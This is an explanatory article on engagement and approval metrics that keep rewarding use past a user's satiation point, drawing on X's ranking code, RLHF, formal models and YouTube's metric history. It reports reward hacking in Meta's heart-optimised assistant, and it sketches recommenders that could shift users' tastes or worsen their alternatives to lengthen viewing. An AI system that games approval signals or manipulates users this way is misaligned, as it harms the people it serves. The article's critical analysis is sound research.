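# Engagement and approval metrics that never saturate, and how recommenders and AI assistants drift from what users need

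## What it means for a metric never to saturate

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products a person sees. An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Companies tune both kinds of product to raise numbers they can record. For recommender systems, these are mostly measures of engagement, meaning how users behave towards content, such as clicks, likes, comments and minutes watched. For assistants, they include approval signals, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies. Companies also track retention for both, which is the share of users who come back after a given number of days.

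These metrics stand in for things that are harder to measure, such as whether a person learned the day's news, laughed, or stopped worrying about a symptom. Those needs are finite. Someone who wanted the news may have it after twenty minutes, and another hour of scrolling adds little or cuts into their sleep. But minutes watched keep rising during that hour, and software tuned to raise them keeps supplying posts.

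### Ranking a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the software builds the feed. The software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. Machine-learning models then predict how the user will respond to each post. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and a final step mixes in advertisements.

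The ranking itself is a weighted sum. For each post the model estimates the probability p of every action it covers, the software multiplies each probability by a weight w, and the total is the score:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Posts with higher scores rank nearer the top. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the weights in X's 2023 release as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In an invented example, the model gives post A a 30% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 1% of a reply, so A scores 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.305. Post B has chances of 5%, 1% and 3%, so it scores 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.44 and ranks first. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0. With that weight and the other two unchanged, A scores 0.22 and B 0.185, so A ranks first even though the posts and the reader are the same. Li and Gao also distinguish predicting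 a reply from deciding what it is worth, which is a judgement the platform makes.

Some weights are negative. *X's algorithm source code drops*, an article in the trade publication PPC Land, lists blocks, mutes and reports among the predictions that lower a post's score. Other weights apply to time. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's reading of the updated code, each second the model expects the user to spend on a post adds 0.004 to the score, so with that coefficient the hundredth second counts as much as the first.

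The weighted sum is only the core of a working system. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that a full ranking formula often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Some estimate whether a post is clickbait or comes from a fake account. This is why Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, quoted in *Recommended Selves* (2026), say that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". Outsiders can rarely check how a platform balances engagement against these other terms. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in X's 2025 release where the running code depends on models, lists or settings that the company left out.

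### Training an assistant on approval

An assistant composes its answers instead of sorting existing posts, so the company has to build the preference into the model beforehand. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process.

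The preferences usually come as comparisons. As the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out, an annotator sees a prompt x with two candidate answers, y and y′, and picks one. The reward model r gives each answer a number, and under the widely used Bradley–Terry model the chance that the annotator prefers y is

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))).

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts r to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective".

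Ordinary users can replace the annotators. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta's assistant. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, and added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which compares product versions on randomly chosen groups of users. The rate of hearts rose 9.7% over the baseline model with a small weight on the heart score, and 28% with three times that weight. Both versions scored worse than the baseline on the helpfulness and safety reward models. Users often gave hearts when closing a conversation, and optimizing too strongly for hearts produced models that repeated "Bye! Sending Love!"

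### Goodhart's law and the satiation point

Hearts, replies and minutes are proxy metrics, measurable quantities that a company optimises in place of the thing it wants. Under Goodhart's law, an idea from economics, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it. Clicks may be a fair guide to which articles interest people while nobody is writing to attract them. Once a platform uses clicks to choose what to show, publishers learn to write headlines that attract clicks but disappoint readers. Stray and Hadfield (2023), in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, take clickbait as proof that something isn't good just because people click on it.

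People disagree about how far the damage goes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that some gap between proxy and intention is unavoidable, that strong optimisation can turn the relation between them negative, and that nobody can locate in advance the point where this happens. The paper is about general-purpose AI, and it defends this bad outcome as the plausible default without proving it for any particular product. Whether a given feed has passed such a point has to be measured.

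Satiation is one way a metric can stop tracking what benefits a person. A satiation point is the level beyond which more of something no longer benefits the person, and a metric never saturates if it keeps rewarding increases past that level. Clickbait is a different failure, because it disappoints from the first click. Even a feed of excellent videos can take a viewer past satiation, because the problem is the quantity. The satiation point also varies with the person, the evening and the need, which makes it hard to write into a formula.

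### Three things "never saturates" can mean

The simplest case is a total with no upper limit. Minutes watched, messages sent and posts viewed all grow for as long as the person continues. A day has only 1,440 minutes, but that is so far beyond anyone's need for entertainment that the limit has no practical effect.

By contrast, rates such as retention and the share of answers that earn a thumbs-up cannot exceed 100%. Below that ceiling, though, a higher rate always counts as better, and the ceiling is often remote: a 28% rise on a base of 0.1% leaves the rate of hearts near 0.13%. Even a rate that reaches its maximum does not necessarily mean the user has had enough. Suppose a student anxious about an exam asks an assistant for reassurance ten times in an evening and approves all ten replies. The approval rate is 100%, but because it is divided by the number of replies, it doesn't show whether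 she needed more than two. Retention, similarly, doesn't distinguish a person who stops using an app because the problem is solved from one who leaves in disgust.

The way companies decide what to release can also keep a metric from saturating. Cunningham and colleagues say a platform can "maximise" a metric in four places: company-wide goals, team goals measured over six to twelve months, launch experiments that typically run for one to two weeks, and the ranking formula. A launch experiment compares a change with the current version. If the company ships whatever raises the metric, each winner becomes the baseline for the next test, so no level is ever enough. This is true of both totals and rates, and it can be true even when the ranking formula contains no term for time. Han and colleagues suggest a milder rule for assistants, which is to block any new model whose predicted rate of hearts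 falls, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. Companies also weigh quality measures when deciding what to launch, so shipping whatever raises the metric is a tendency that is stronger at some companies than at others.

### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a person who watches videos for t minutes in an evening gets a benefit of 6t − 0.1t², in arbitrary units. The benefit grows at first by 6 units a minute. This rate falls by 0.2 with every minute watched and reaches zero at t = 30, the satiation point.

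| Minutes watched | Benefit to the viewer | Capped metric (smaller of t and 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 30 | 90 | 30 |
| 40 | 80 | 30 |
| 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 90 | −270 | 30 |

Benefit peaks at a value of 90, falls to zero after an hour, and is deeply negative after an hour and a half. The metric "minutes" increases with every row of the table.

Suppose a company's viewers start at 20 minutes, and it ships seventy small changes, each of which wins its A/B test by adding 1% to viewing time. If the gains last and compound, viewing doubles to about 40 minutes. The first 41 changes raise the benefit from 80 to 90, and the remaining 29 bring it back to about 80, but the company's dashboard shows the same 1% gain for all seventy. Early experience would even have taught the staff that more minutes mean happier viewers, which would have been true for about the first two years of launches.

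If the metric is changed to the smaller of t and 30, minutes after the 30th add nothing to the score, so a change that lengthens an evening's viewing from 30 minutes to 40 no longer wins a test. But the cap doesn't reward reducing viewing to 30 minutes either. The score is 30 at both 30 and 90 minutes, even though the viewer is 360 units worse off at 90. To reward that reduction, the metric would have to penalize the extra minutes.

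Someone must also know that the cap should be 30 minutes. A cap of 60 would reward every minute up to the point where the benefit has vanished. With a cap of 30 for everyone, a viewer who has had enough after 10 minutes still gets pushed to keep watching, while one who would gladly watch for 50 gets less than he wants. If the cap applies per session, three sessions in one evening would count as 90 minutes. Half an hour of clickbait would also score the same as half an hour of a fine documentary. Formulas that level off like this also exist for training AI models, and they raise the same questions.

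### The case for engagement

Engagement became the standard signal for good practical reasons. A platform may want revenue, contented users and return visits, but its software can't use these goals directly to choose the next post. It can use engagement, because every post shown gets a response, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains. Surveys reach a small fraction of users, while platforms can collect billions of clicks and viewing times at almost no cost.

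People also return more to feeds ranked by predicted engagement. The essay *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) puts the long-run gain over chronological feeds at 1% to 9% in daily active users, with larger gains in time spent. Cunningham and colleagues report that in experiments in 2020, largely chronological feeds cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Those feeds were compared with the full production ranking, which included quality terms, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to engagement prediction. Time spent is also poor evidence here because the value of the extra time is in doubt. Coming back another day is better evidence because it is a fresh choice, though habit can produce it too. For assistants, Han and colleagues found that a rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher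 odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation may only mean that people who like the product use it more.

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the idea that behaviour shows what people want, and *Ranking by Engagement* describes engineers who consider it paternalistic to judge quality any other way. Their objection has some merit, because real viewers, unlike the invented one, don't come with a formula for benefit, and an outsider who decides that thirty minutes is enough may be wrong about a particular person's evening. Asking people may not solve this either. The same essay reports that survey answers mostly agree with engagement, and that people often rate misinformation as "informative".

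The argument is weakest where appeal and value diverge over time. According to the essay, if shops sold apples by looks alone, we would get handsome apples with little taste. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking formula that left out some quality terms, mainly those against clickbait and pages built to carry advertising. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users viewed about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. A two-week launch test could easily have picked the worse formula. Targeting long-term retention would have corrected that mistake, because the users drifted away. It would help less with content that people keep returning to. According to *Ranking by Engagement*, demoting abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics often lowers retention.

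## Models in which engagement rises while benefit falls

The viewer in the worked example kept watching after the thirtieth minute even though every further minute made the evening worse, and the example didn't explain why. If people stopped as soon as they had had enough, longer viewing would usually mean better videos, and a company could try to increase minutes watched without worrying about harming users. Researchers have built several mathematical models in which people fail to stop, or in which the metric leaves out something they value. These models can show what would have to be true of users and content for rising engagement to harm users, but not how often real users end up worse off.

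### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, so the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl. The guest eats those too and regrets it. Like the host, the platform in the model means well. It aims only to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

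Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the current item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay, taking into account that the impulsive self may take over again later. The model defines the user's utility as the reflective self's gains and losses alone. Someone who treats all behaviour as revealed preference would reject that definition, and the disagreement can't be settled mathematically.

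Four quantities determine what happens:

- p, the "moreishness" of the content, is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.
- q, its "span", is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self still wants more. This phase lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, which is the satiation point in this model. The user can't leave yet, though, if the last item hooked the impulsive self. The second phase lasts p/(1−p) items on average, and each of them costs W, because the user gets nothing from the content and gives up the alternative. Adding the phases gives the expected number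 of items T and the expected utility S:

T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

S = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If S would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and the user never opens the app, so both quantities are zero. Here are two invented kinds of content, with W set to 1:

| Content | p | q | v | Items wanted | Items watched | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History explainers | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
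| Celebrity gossip | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 5 | 9 | 0.5 |

The gossip sessions are 71% longer and bring less than a tenth of the benefit. But long sessions can also serve people well. A cookery series with p = 0.5, q = 0.875 and v = 1.9 also holds people for nine items on average, and its utility is 6.2 because they wanted eight of the nine. A company that records only session length can't distinguish between these two cases.

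Suppose the company gradually makes the gossip more moreish and changes nothing else. Sessions lengthen to 9.5 items when p reaches about 0.82. At that point the user's utility is zero, and with any further increase the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user exactly as well off as without the app. The company's data would show sessions growing steadily until the user suddenly left.

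In the basic model, users have some chance of becoming satiated after each item. In a variant, the value of each item shrinks by a constant factor as the session goes on, and users behave in much the same way.

### When longer sessions are a good sign

Content that hooks people is often also more enjoyable, so a company may be unable to change p without changing v. Take q = 0.8, W = 1 and a catalogue in which v = 1.5 + p. With no moreishness, users watch 5 items and gain 2.5. Their utility peaks at 4.0 when p is about 0.55 and sessions average 6.2 items. At p = 0.87, sessions reach 11.9 items and utility is back to zero. Sessions lengthen both before and after the peak, so session data look the same whether utility is rising or falling.

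Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement and utility can favour different content in only two ways. The most engaging content may be more moreish than the most useful content, or it may have a longer span and a lower value per item, as when someone who wants to fix a tap gets a long series of videos instead of one short one. The second can happen even without an impulsive self (p = 0). With W = 1, a concise course with span q = 0.5 and value per item v = 4 takes 2 items and yields a utility of 6, while a padded course with q = 0.8 and v = 1.8 takes 5 items and yields 4.

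There are also catalogues where maximising engagement does little harm. If no item has moreishness above α, and every item's value lies within β of some common value v₀, the utility lost by maximising engagement is at most

2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α),

where T is the session length at the point that is best for users. With α and β both 0.05, v₀ = 2 and sessions of five items, the loss is at most 0.61 out of a utility of about 5. With α and β at 0.5 the bound is 7.5, which guarantees nothing. So the defence of engagement holds for a catalogue where nothing is very moreish and everything is about equally worthwhile. A general-purpose video feed is unlikely to meet the second condition, let alone the first.

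A company could learn more by surveying users after their sessions. In the model, satisfaction rises with session length for content like the history explainers and falls with it for content like the gossip. The company could also ask how long people had meant to stay. These results are theoretical and assume a user who correctly forecasts his own weakness and sees items drawn at random from an unchanging pool. The paper reports no data from a real platform. It takes the conflict between the selves from earlier psychology and economics, and researchers have since tried to measure that conflict in experiments with time limits.

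### What the metric leaves out

Optimisation can hurt people even when they have no inner conflict about what they want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but limited resources mean that they can't all be high at once. The designer gives the system a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the system raises the proxy step by step for as long as it can.

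Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four may add up to no more than 100, which stands for limited attention and space on the screen. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, since diversity is costly to measure and well-being extremely hard. With invented starting values, optimisation could go like this:

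| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6 | 18.6 |
| Best for users | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early optimisation helps because revenue and engagement quality start low and are easy to raise. The last step has the worst trade-off, raising the proxy by 0.14 while lowering utility by almost 1.9.

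The main theorem gives the condition under which such a decline is unavoidable. For any level of utility u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u must form a closed and bounded set, which loosely means that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. If this holds for every u, optimising any fixed proxy that omits even one attribute eventually pushes utility down to u or lower, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it fails for some u, the decline is no longer guaranteed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler sufficient test, which requires utility and resource use each to be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. It also requires that every extra unit of an attribute use at least some minimum of resources, and that the benefit per unit of resource shrink towards zero as the attribute grows.

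A feed meets some of these conditions better than others. Attention is a shared resource, since a minute spent on one video isn't available for another video or for sleep. Engagement metrics also omit things people value. The assumption that more of every attribute is better seems wrong for minutes watched, since people reach a point where they've had enough. One can keep the assumption by treating an extra hour of video as worth a little in itself and attributing the harm to what it displaces, such as sleep.

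Unlimited decline is the part of the theorem that fits feeds worst. Nobody can lose more than one night's sleep per night, and even in the four-attribute example the loss stops once diversity and well-being reach zero. For a feed, the theorem supports the weaker claim that if something the metric omits can fall far enough, full optimisation leaves users worse off than they were at the start. The theorem doesn't establish whether it can fall that far, because that depends on facts about people's lives.

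The theorem also assumes that nobody revises the proxy. Adding more terms to a ranking formula doesn't avoid the theorem's result as long as one attribute is missing, but changing the formula during optimization can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a designer can improve outcomes steadily by always promoting the attributes that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resource, and by updating the list before it goes out of date. In the example, this means promoting revenue at the start and stopping when all four attributes reach 5. The proof requires a system that never wastes resources and changes things slowly enough for people to react. It also requires the designer to know how much users would gain from a little more well-being, the attribute that nobody could measure in the example.

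Even a small error in a proxy can make engagement rise while benefit falls. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to the final one. The final goal gives a large reward M but then commits the agent to a very long spell in an ordinary state. If the proxy wrongly gives M/20 for each step at the intermediate goal, the agent does best by staying there forever. If the ordinary spell lasts a hundred steps, for example, pursuing the final goal yields about M/100 a step on average, a fifth of what staying yields. Following the news is similar. Once a reader knows what happened today, there is little more to gain until tomorrow, so a metric that gives slight credit for every minute of looking can favour a feed that never fully informs the reader.

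### Valuable items that engagement undercounts

Optimizing for engagement can also steer a system away from items that people would value highly. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that shows two items at each visit. The user takes the better one or does something else. Popular items have an average value of 1 for everybody. Niche items are worth (1−f)/f to a small fraction f of users and −1 to the rest, so their average value over all users is zero. If f is 1%, a niche item is worth 99 to its fans.

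Engagement in this model counts one whenever the user takes either item. When f is small enough, the most engaging policy is to show two popular items every time, and users then take one on 84% of visits. Switching a fan to niche items could raise that figure by at most 16 percentage points, but it would raise the fan's utility from under 2 per visit to about 99.

The alternative policy, PEAR, starts by showing one popular and one niche item. It keeps doing so while the user's choices suggest that he is at least as likely to be a fan as a random person, and otherwise reverts to two popular items. A user who dislikes niche items takes one only about 9% of the time, so the trial usually ends after one visit. The cost therefore depends on how much weight the platform puts on later visits, which the discount factor expresses (0 means that only the present visit counts):

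| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

These numbers come from formulas in the limit where f approaches zero. Nearly all of the gain goes to the few fans, while everyone else loses slightly during the trial. The gain also depends on the assumption that a taste becomes more intense as it becomes rarer, without any upper limit. Besbes and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations where the platform didn't know the values in advance, and found a similar pattern when few users liked niche content. Their users never have too much of anything, and the paper leaves satiation to future work. It does show that a company needn't always choose between engagement and benefit, because a brief experiment can involve almost no loss.

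Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, return to the inner conflict and apply it to the choice between items. Each item has an "enrichment" value, its long-term benefit, and a "temptation" value, its immediate pull. The user picks the item with the highest weighted average of the two. If a user weights enrichment at 0.25 and temptation at 0.75, a documentary with enrichment 8 and temptation 2 scores 3.5, and an evening walk with enrichment 5 and temptation 2 scores 2.75, so she watches the documentary. If the platform then adds a prank clip with enrichment 1 and temptation 6, the clip scores 4.75 and she picks it instead. The extra recommendation reduces her benefit from 8 to 1, whereas in ordinary models of choice an extra option can't hurt because people can ignore it.

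Ranking purely by enrichment can also fail users. Someone whose alternative is online gambling will pass over a worthy lecture but might watch an entertaining science programme. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, given the user's likely reaction and alternatives. For a student who should be revising, this can mean recommending something dull enough that she goes back to her revision.

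The researchers tested the policy on 1,000 simulated users with 250 items, and it beat four simpler rankings. In the runs where the platform's content was better for people than their alternatives, ranking by clicks beat ranking by enrichment because it kept users away from worse things. This result favours engagement, but it depends on what people would otherwise be doing. A further test used film ratings from the MovieLens website, with simulated clicks. The researchers assumed that ratings reflected enrichment alone, fitted their own model to the data, and then treated the fitted values as the truth when comparing the rankings. The test therefore shows that the method can run on real ratings, but not that real viewers would be better off.

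### Users who leave and users who return

In the two-selves model, users stay away whenever they expect to lose by visiting. This prevents them from ending up worse off than without the product, but a company that maximises session length can still take away all the benefit above that level, as it did with the gossip. This partly answers an obvious objection to all these models, that a company has to look after its customers to keep them because people who get nothing from a product will stop using it.

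The objection becomes stronger when users differ. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a population whose alternatives are worth anything from 0.5 to 1 per item, with equal likelihood. The content has q = 0.5, and its value rises with moreishness from 1 towards 1.7. Working through their formulas gives these results, where the last two columns average over everyone, including those who stay away:

| Moreishness | Share who visit | Items per visitor | Items per person | Utility per person |
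|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 2.33 | 2.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 92% | 2.67 | 2.45 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 62% | 3.50 | 2.18 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 38% | 4.33 | 1.63 | 0.15 |

A company that measures only the people who still visit sees sessions get longer with each row of the table. A company that tracks total viewing across the whole population would stop near 0.4, where utility is only slightly below its peak. In this population, counting the people who leave corrects most of the drift.

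That correction depends on people leaving promptly. Users in the model know exactly what a visit will be worth and stop as soon as it isn't worthwhile. In the Facebook experiment, users whose feeds were ranked with weaker quality terms became less active than other users, but only over a much longer period than a launch test. People with poor alternatives may also stay with a product that does little for them.

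Return visits may nevertheless contain information that session length lacks. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to extract it from the timing of returns. They assume that every session makes further visits more likely through two separate effects. One comes from impulse and fades fast, and the other comes from real utility and fades slowly. The rate of visits at time t is

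μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t−t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t−t′))],

where μ is the user's basic rate and the sum runs over all earlier visits t′. The α terms measure how strongly a session's content acts on impulse (1) and utility (2), and the β terms are the speeds at which the effects fade. In most of the simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. After one unit of time, about 2% of the impulse effect remains and 37% of the utility effect, so later returns are mostly evidence of utility.

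Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects if they fade at different speeds and the user has seen a sufficiently varied range of items. When the speeds are equal, the estimates of what the user values become very poor, which is a serious limitation because a habit might well last as long as a real benefit. The proof also assumes that the content of a session doesn't depend on when the user visited before, but many feeds adapt to the timing of past visits. The researchers tested the method only on data simulated from the model it assumes. In those simulations, ranking by estimated utility achieved the best possible result, while ranking by engagement lost almost half of it with even a small conflict between impulse and utility. The method also needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, or about a million sessions, for a single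 simulated user, though the researchers suggest pooling people who behave alike.

Using return visits as evidence of utility is different from optimizing for them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could raise its daily active users by keeping the impulse effect strong enough that people keep coming back. Their model would still distinguish these visits from worthwhile ones, which a plain count of visits can't do.

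### Planning ahead by changing the user

Giving more weight to the long term may help correct metrics that reward quick impulses. In the PEAR model, this patience makes the platform more willing to discover what people like, but the model assumes that each person's tastes are fixed. If recommendations can change tastes, patience also gives the platform an incentive to change them.

Suppose a man watches ten minutes of music videos every evening. If the system showed him angry political clips instead, he would watch only six minutes an evening for the first ten evenings, but by then he would have acquired the taste and would watch fourteen minutes an evening from then on. A system that looks one evening ahead chooses music. Over twenty evenings both plans total 200 minutes, but over thirty the political clips total 340 minutes and the music 300. A system that looks thirty evenings ahead can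 therefore choose the political clips without any concept of persuasion, just by finding that they lead to a higher total.

A system could also gain by making the user's alternatives worse. In the two-selves model, take content with q = 0.9 and v = 1.5. If the alternative is worth 1 per item, the company can stretch sessions to 15 items before the user quits. If he has lost friends and hobbies by spending his evenings online, and the alternative falls to 0.5 per item, the limit rises to 30 items. He still visits by choice, and visiting is still better than the alternative, so the loss doesn't show up in his behaviour or his departure rate.

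The formal models in this section don't cover such changes. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction, where past consumption alters what a person will enjoy later, and both they and Agarwal and colleagues leave addiction out. If a model included it, someone would have to decide which of a person's preferences should count, and better measurement can't settle that. The man who now enjoys the political clips may sincerely report that he is satisfied, although his earlier self would have objected.

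The examples show that an incentive exists, but its effect on a product depends on how the product works. Software that only predicts a user's reaction to the next post cannot plan thirty evenings ahead. But a company that runs long experiments and keeps whichever version brings people back most often could still end up with one that changes what users want, without anyone intending it.

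## YouTube's moves from clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube has changed the main proxy metric it uses to rank videos several times since 2008, and its staff have publicly explained what was wrong with the earlier ones. Most of the figures come from the company itself, and two papers by its engineers give more detail about the changes.

### From clicks to minutes

Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building YouTube's recommendation software, describes its beginnings in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post for YouTube. The early site ranked videos by popularity and listed the most popular on a single "Trending" page. Few people watched the videos listed there, and most viewing came from searches or links on other sites. The team then began to personalise recommendations by comparing each viewer with others who had similar habits, and it treated a click as a sign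 that someone would like a video. A video's place in search results also depended largely on its hits and likes until October 2012, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012).

Goodrow explains the problem with measuring clicks using the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. She clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds a man in his bedroom talking about the match, then tries another video and finds another fan talking. By the time she reaches the real footage, she has clicked on several videos she didn't want, and each of those clicks has counted as a success.

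In March 2012 YouTube began choosing its suggested videos by watch time, and in October it announced the same change for search. Between those dates, its post *Why We Focus on Watch Time* told video makers that YouTube now favoured videos that lengthened a person's whole viewing session, including whatever they watched afterwards. The post treats longer viewing as a sign that viewers are "happier with the content they've found". In the two-selves model, that inference fails for content that is hard to stop watching. The post also states commercial aims, noting that households still watched several hours of television a day and that more viewing would bring video makers more revenue.

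Some of those video makers were already adapting to the new measure. A few had shortened their videos so viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this could backfire because the software evaluated the whole session.

According to Goodrow, views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube began using watch time in its recommendations, but the company kept the change. The 2012 post reports that total viewing time rose immediately. If both statements are true of the same period, the average view must have lengthened by more than 25%. Softpedia, a technology news site, reported a smaller increase, from 3.39 minutes per video in January to 3.95, and said that total time on YouTube had fallen. With 20% fewer views, an increase of that size would leave total time about 7% lower. But Softpedia says views began falling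 in January, two months before the change to suggested videos, so the figures may not describe the same event, and only YouTube's daily totals could settle the disagreement.

In 2012 people watched over 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, or roughly 130 million a day. By 2017 they watched a billion hours a day, according to a YouTube figure cited in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), an academic study of the site's feedback buttons. That is growth of about 50% a year, which matches the rate YouTube gave in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. The audience and the catalogue were growing too, so nobody can attribute all of the increase to the ranking.

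### Teaching a model to predict minutes

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a way to rank videos by watch time. One neural network picks candidate videos and another ranks them. The ranking network learns from records of videos shown to people, each marked as clicked or not clicked. With equal weights, it would learn the odds of a click, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times people passed the video over. The engineers instead weighted each clicked record by how long the person watched, and gave each unclicked record a weight of 1.

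This changes what the network learns. As the blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* derives, the new odds are the ordinary odds multiplied by the watch time:

weighted odds = pT / (1 − p),

where p is the chance of a click and T is the average number of minutes watched after one. When clicks are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, and the result is close to pT, the minutes the site can expect each time it shows the video. Here are two invented videos, each shown 1,000 times:

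| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Ordinary odds | Weighted odds | True minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan talking, misleading thumbnail | 100 | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.05 |
| Match highlights | 40 | 6 | 0.042 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first, while ranking by weighted odds puts the highlights first by a wide margin. The weighted odds approximate expected watch time less accurately when a high share of the people who see a video click on it. If half of them click, the weighted odds are double the true expected watch time.

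The weighting deals well with content that disappoints viewers within seconds, but it doesn't address excessive viewing, because a viewer's fifth hour of the evening counts as much as the first.

### Adding satisfaction

Goodrow admits that he sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. He writes that YouTube didn't want viewers to regret the time they spent watching, so it needed a better measure of what they got from it.

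YouTube uses surveys to measure "valued watchtime". It asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and asks why if the rating is high or low. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts. Suppose a viewer watches 25 minutes of cookery and gives it five stars, 40 minutes of pranks and gives them two, and 10 minutes of news and gives it four. Her watch time is 75 minutes, but her valued watchtime is 35.

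This improves on counting all minutes alike, since the pranks no longer help. But valued watch time still has no upper limit, because the stars go to individual videos. As with the anxious student's ten approved replies, the ratings don't show whether the total was too much. Twelve excellent half-hour documentaries on a work night can earn 360 valued minutes, even if the viewer would have preferred to stop after two.

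By 2019 YouTube had built satisfaction into its ranking software. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong et al., 2019) describes the system that chose what to suggest beside the video a person was watching. For each of a few hundred candidates, the system predicted engagement behaviours, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction behaviours, including likes, ratings and dismissals, where a user removes a suggestion. It combined these predictions by "weighted multiplication", and engineers tuned the weights by hand to do well on both groups.

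The paper doesn't give the weights, but an example shows why they matter, assuming each weight is an exponent on a prediction. Suppose the model predicts that a prank compilation will hold someone for 12 minutes and earn 2.5 stars, and that a cookery lesson will hold them for 8 minutes and earn 4.5 stars. With both weights at 1, the lesson wins by 36 to 30. If the weight on stars drops to 0.5, the compilation wins by about 19 to 17. Because the predictions are multiplied, a low rating reduces the value of every predicted minute. But ratings can't exceed five stars, while watch time has no such limit, so enough extra viewing can always make up for a poor rating. With both weights at 1, a compilation that held people for 15 minutes would beat the lesson again.

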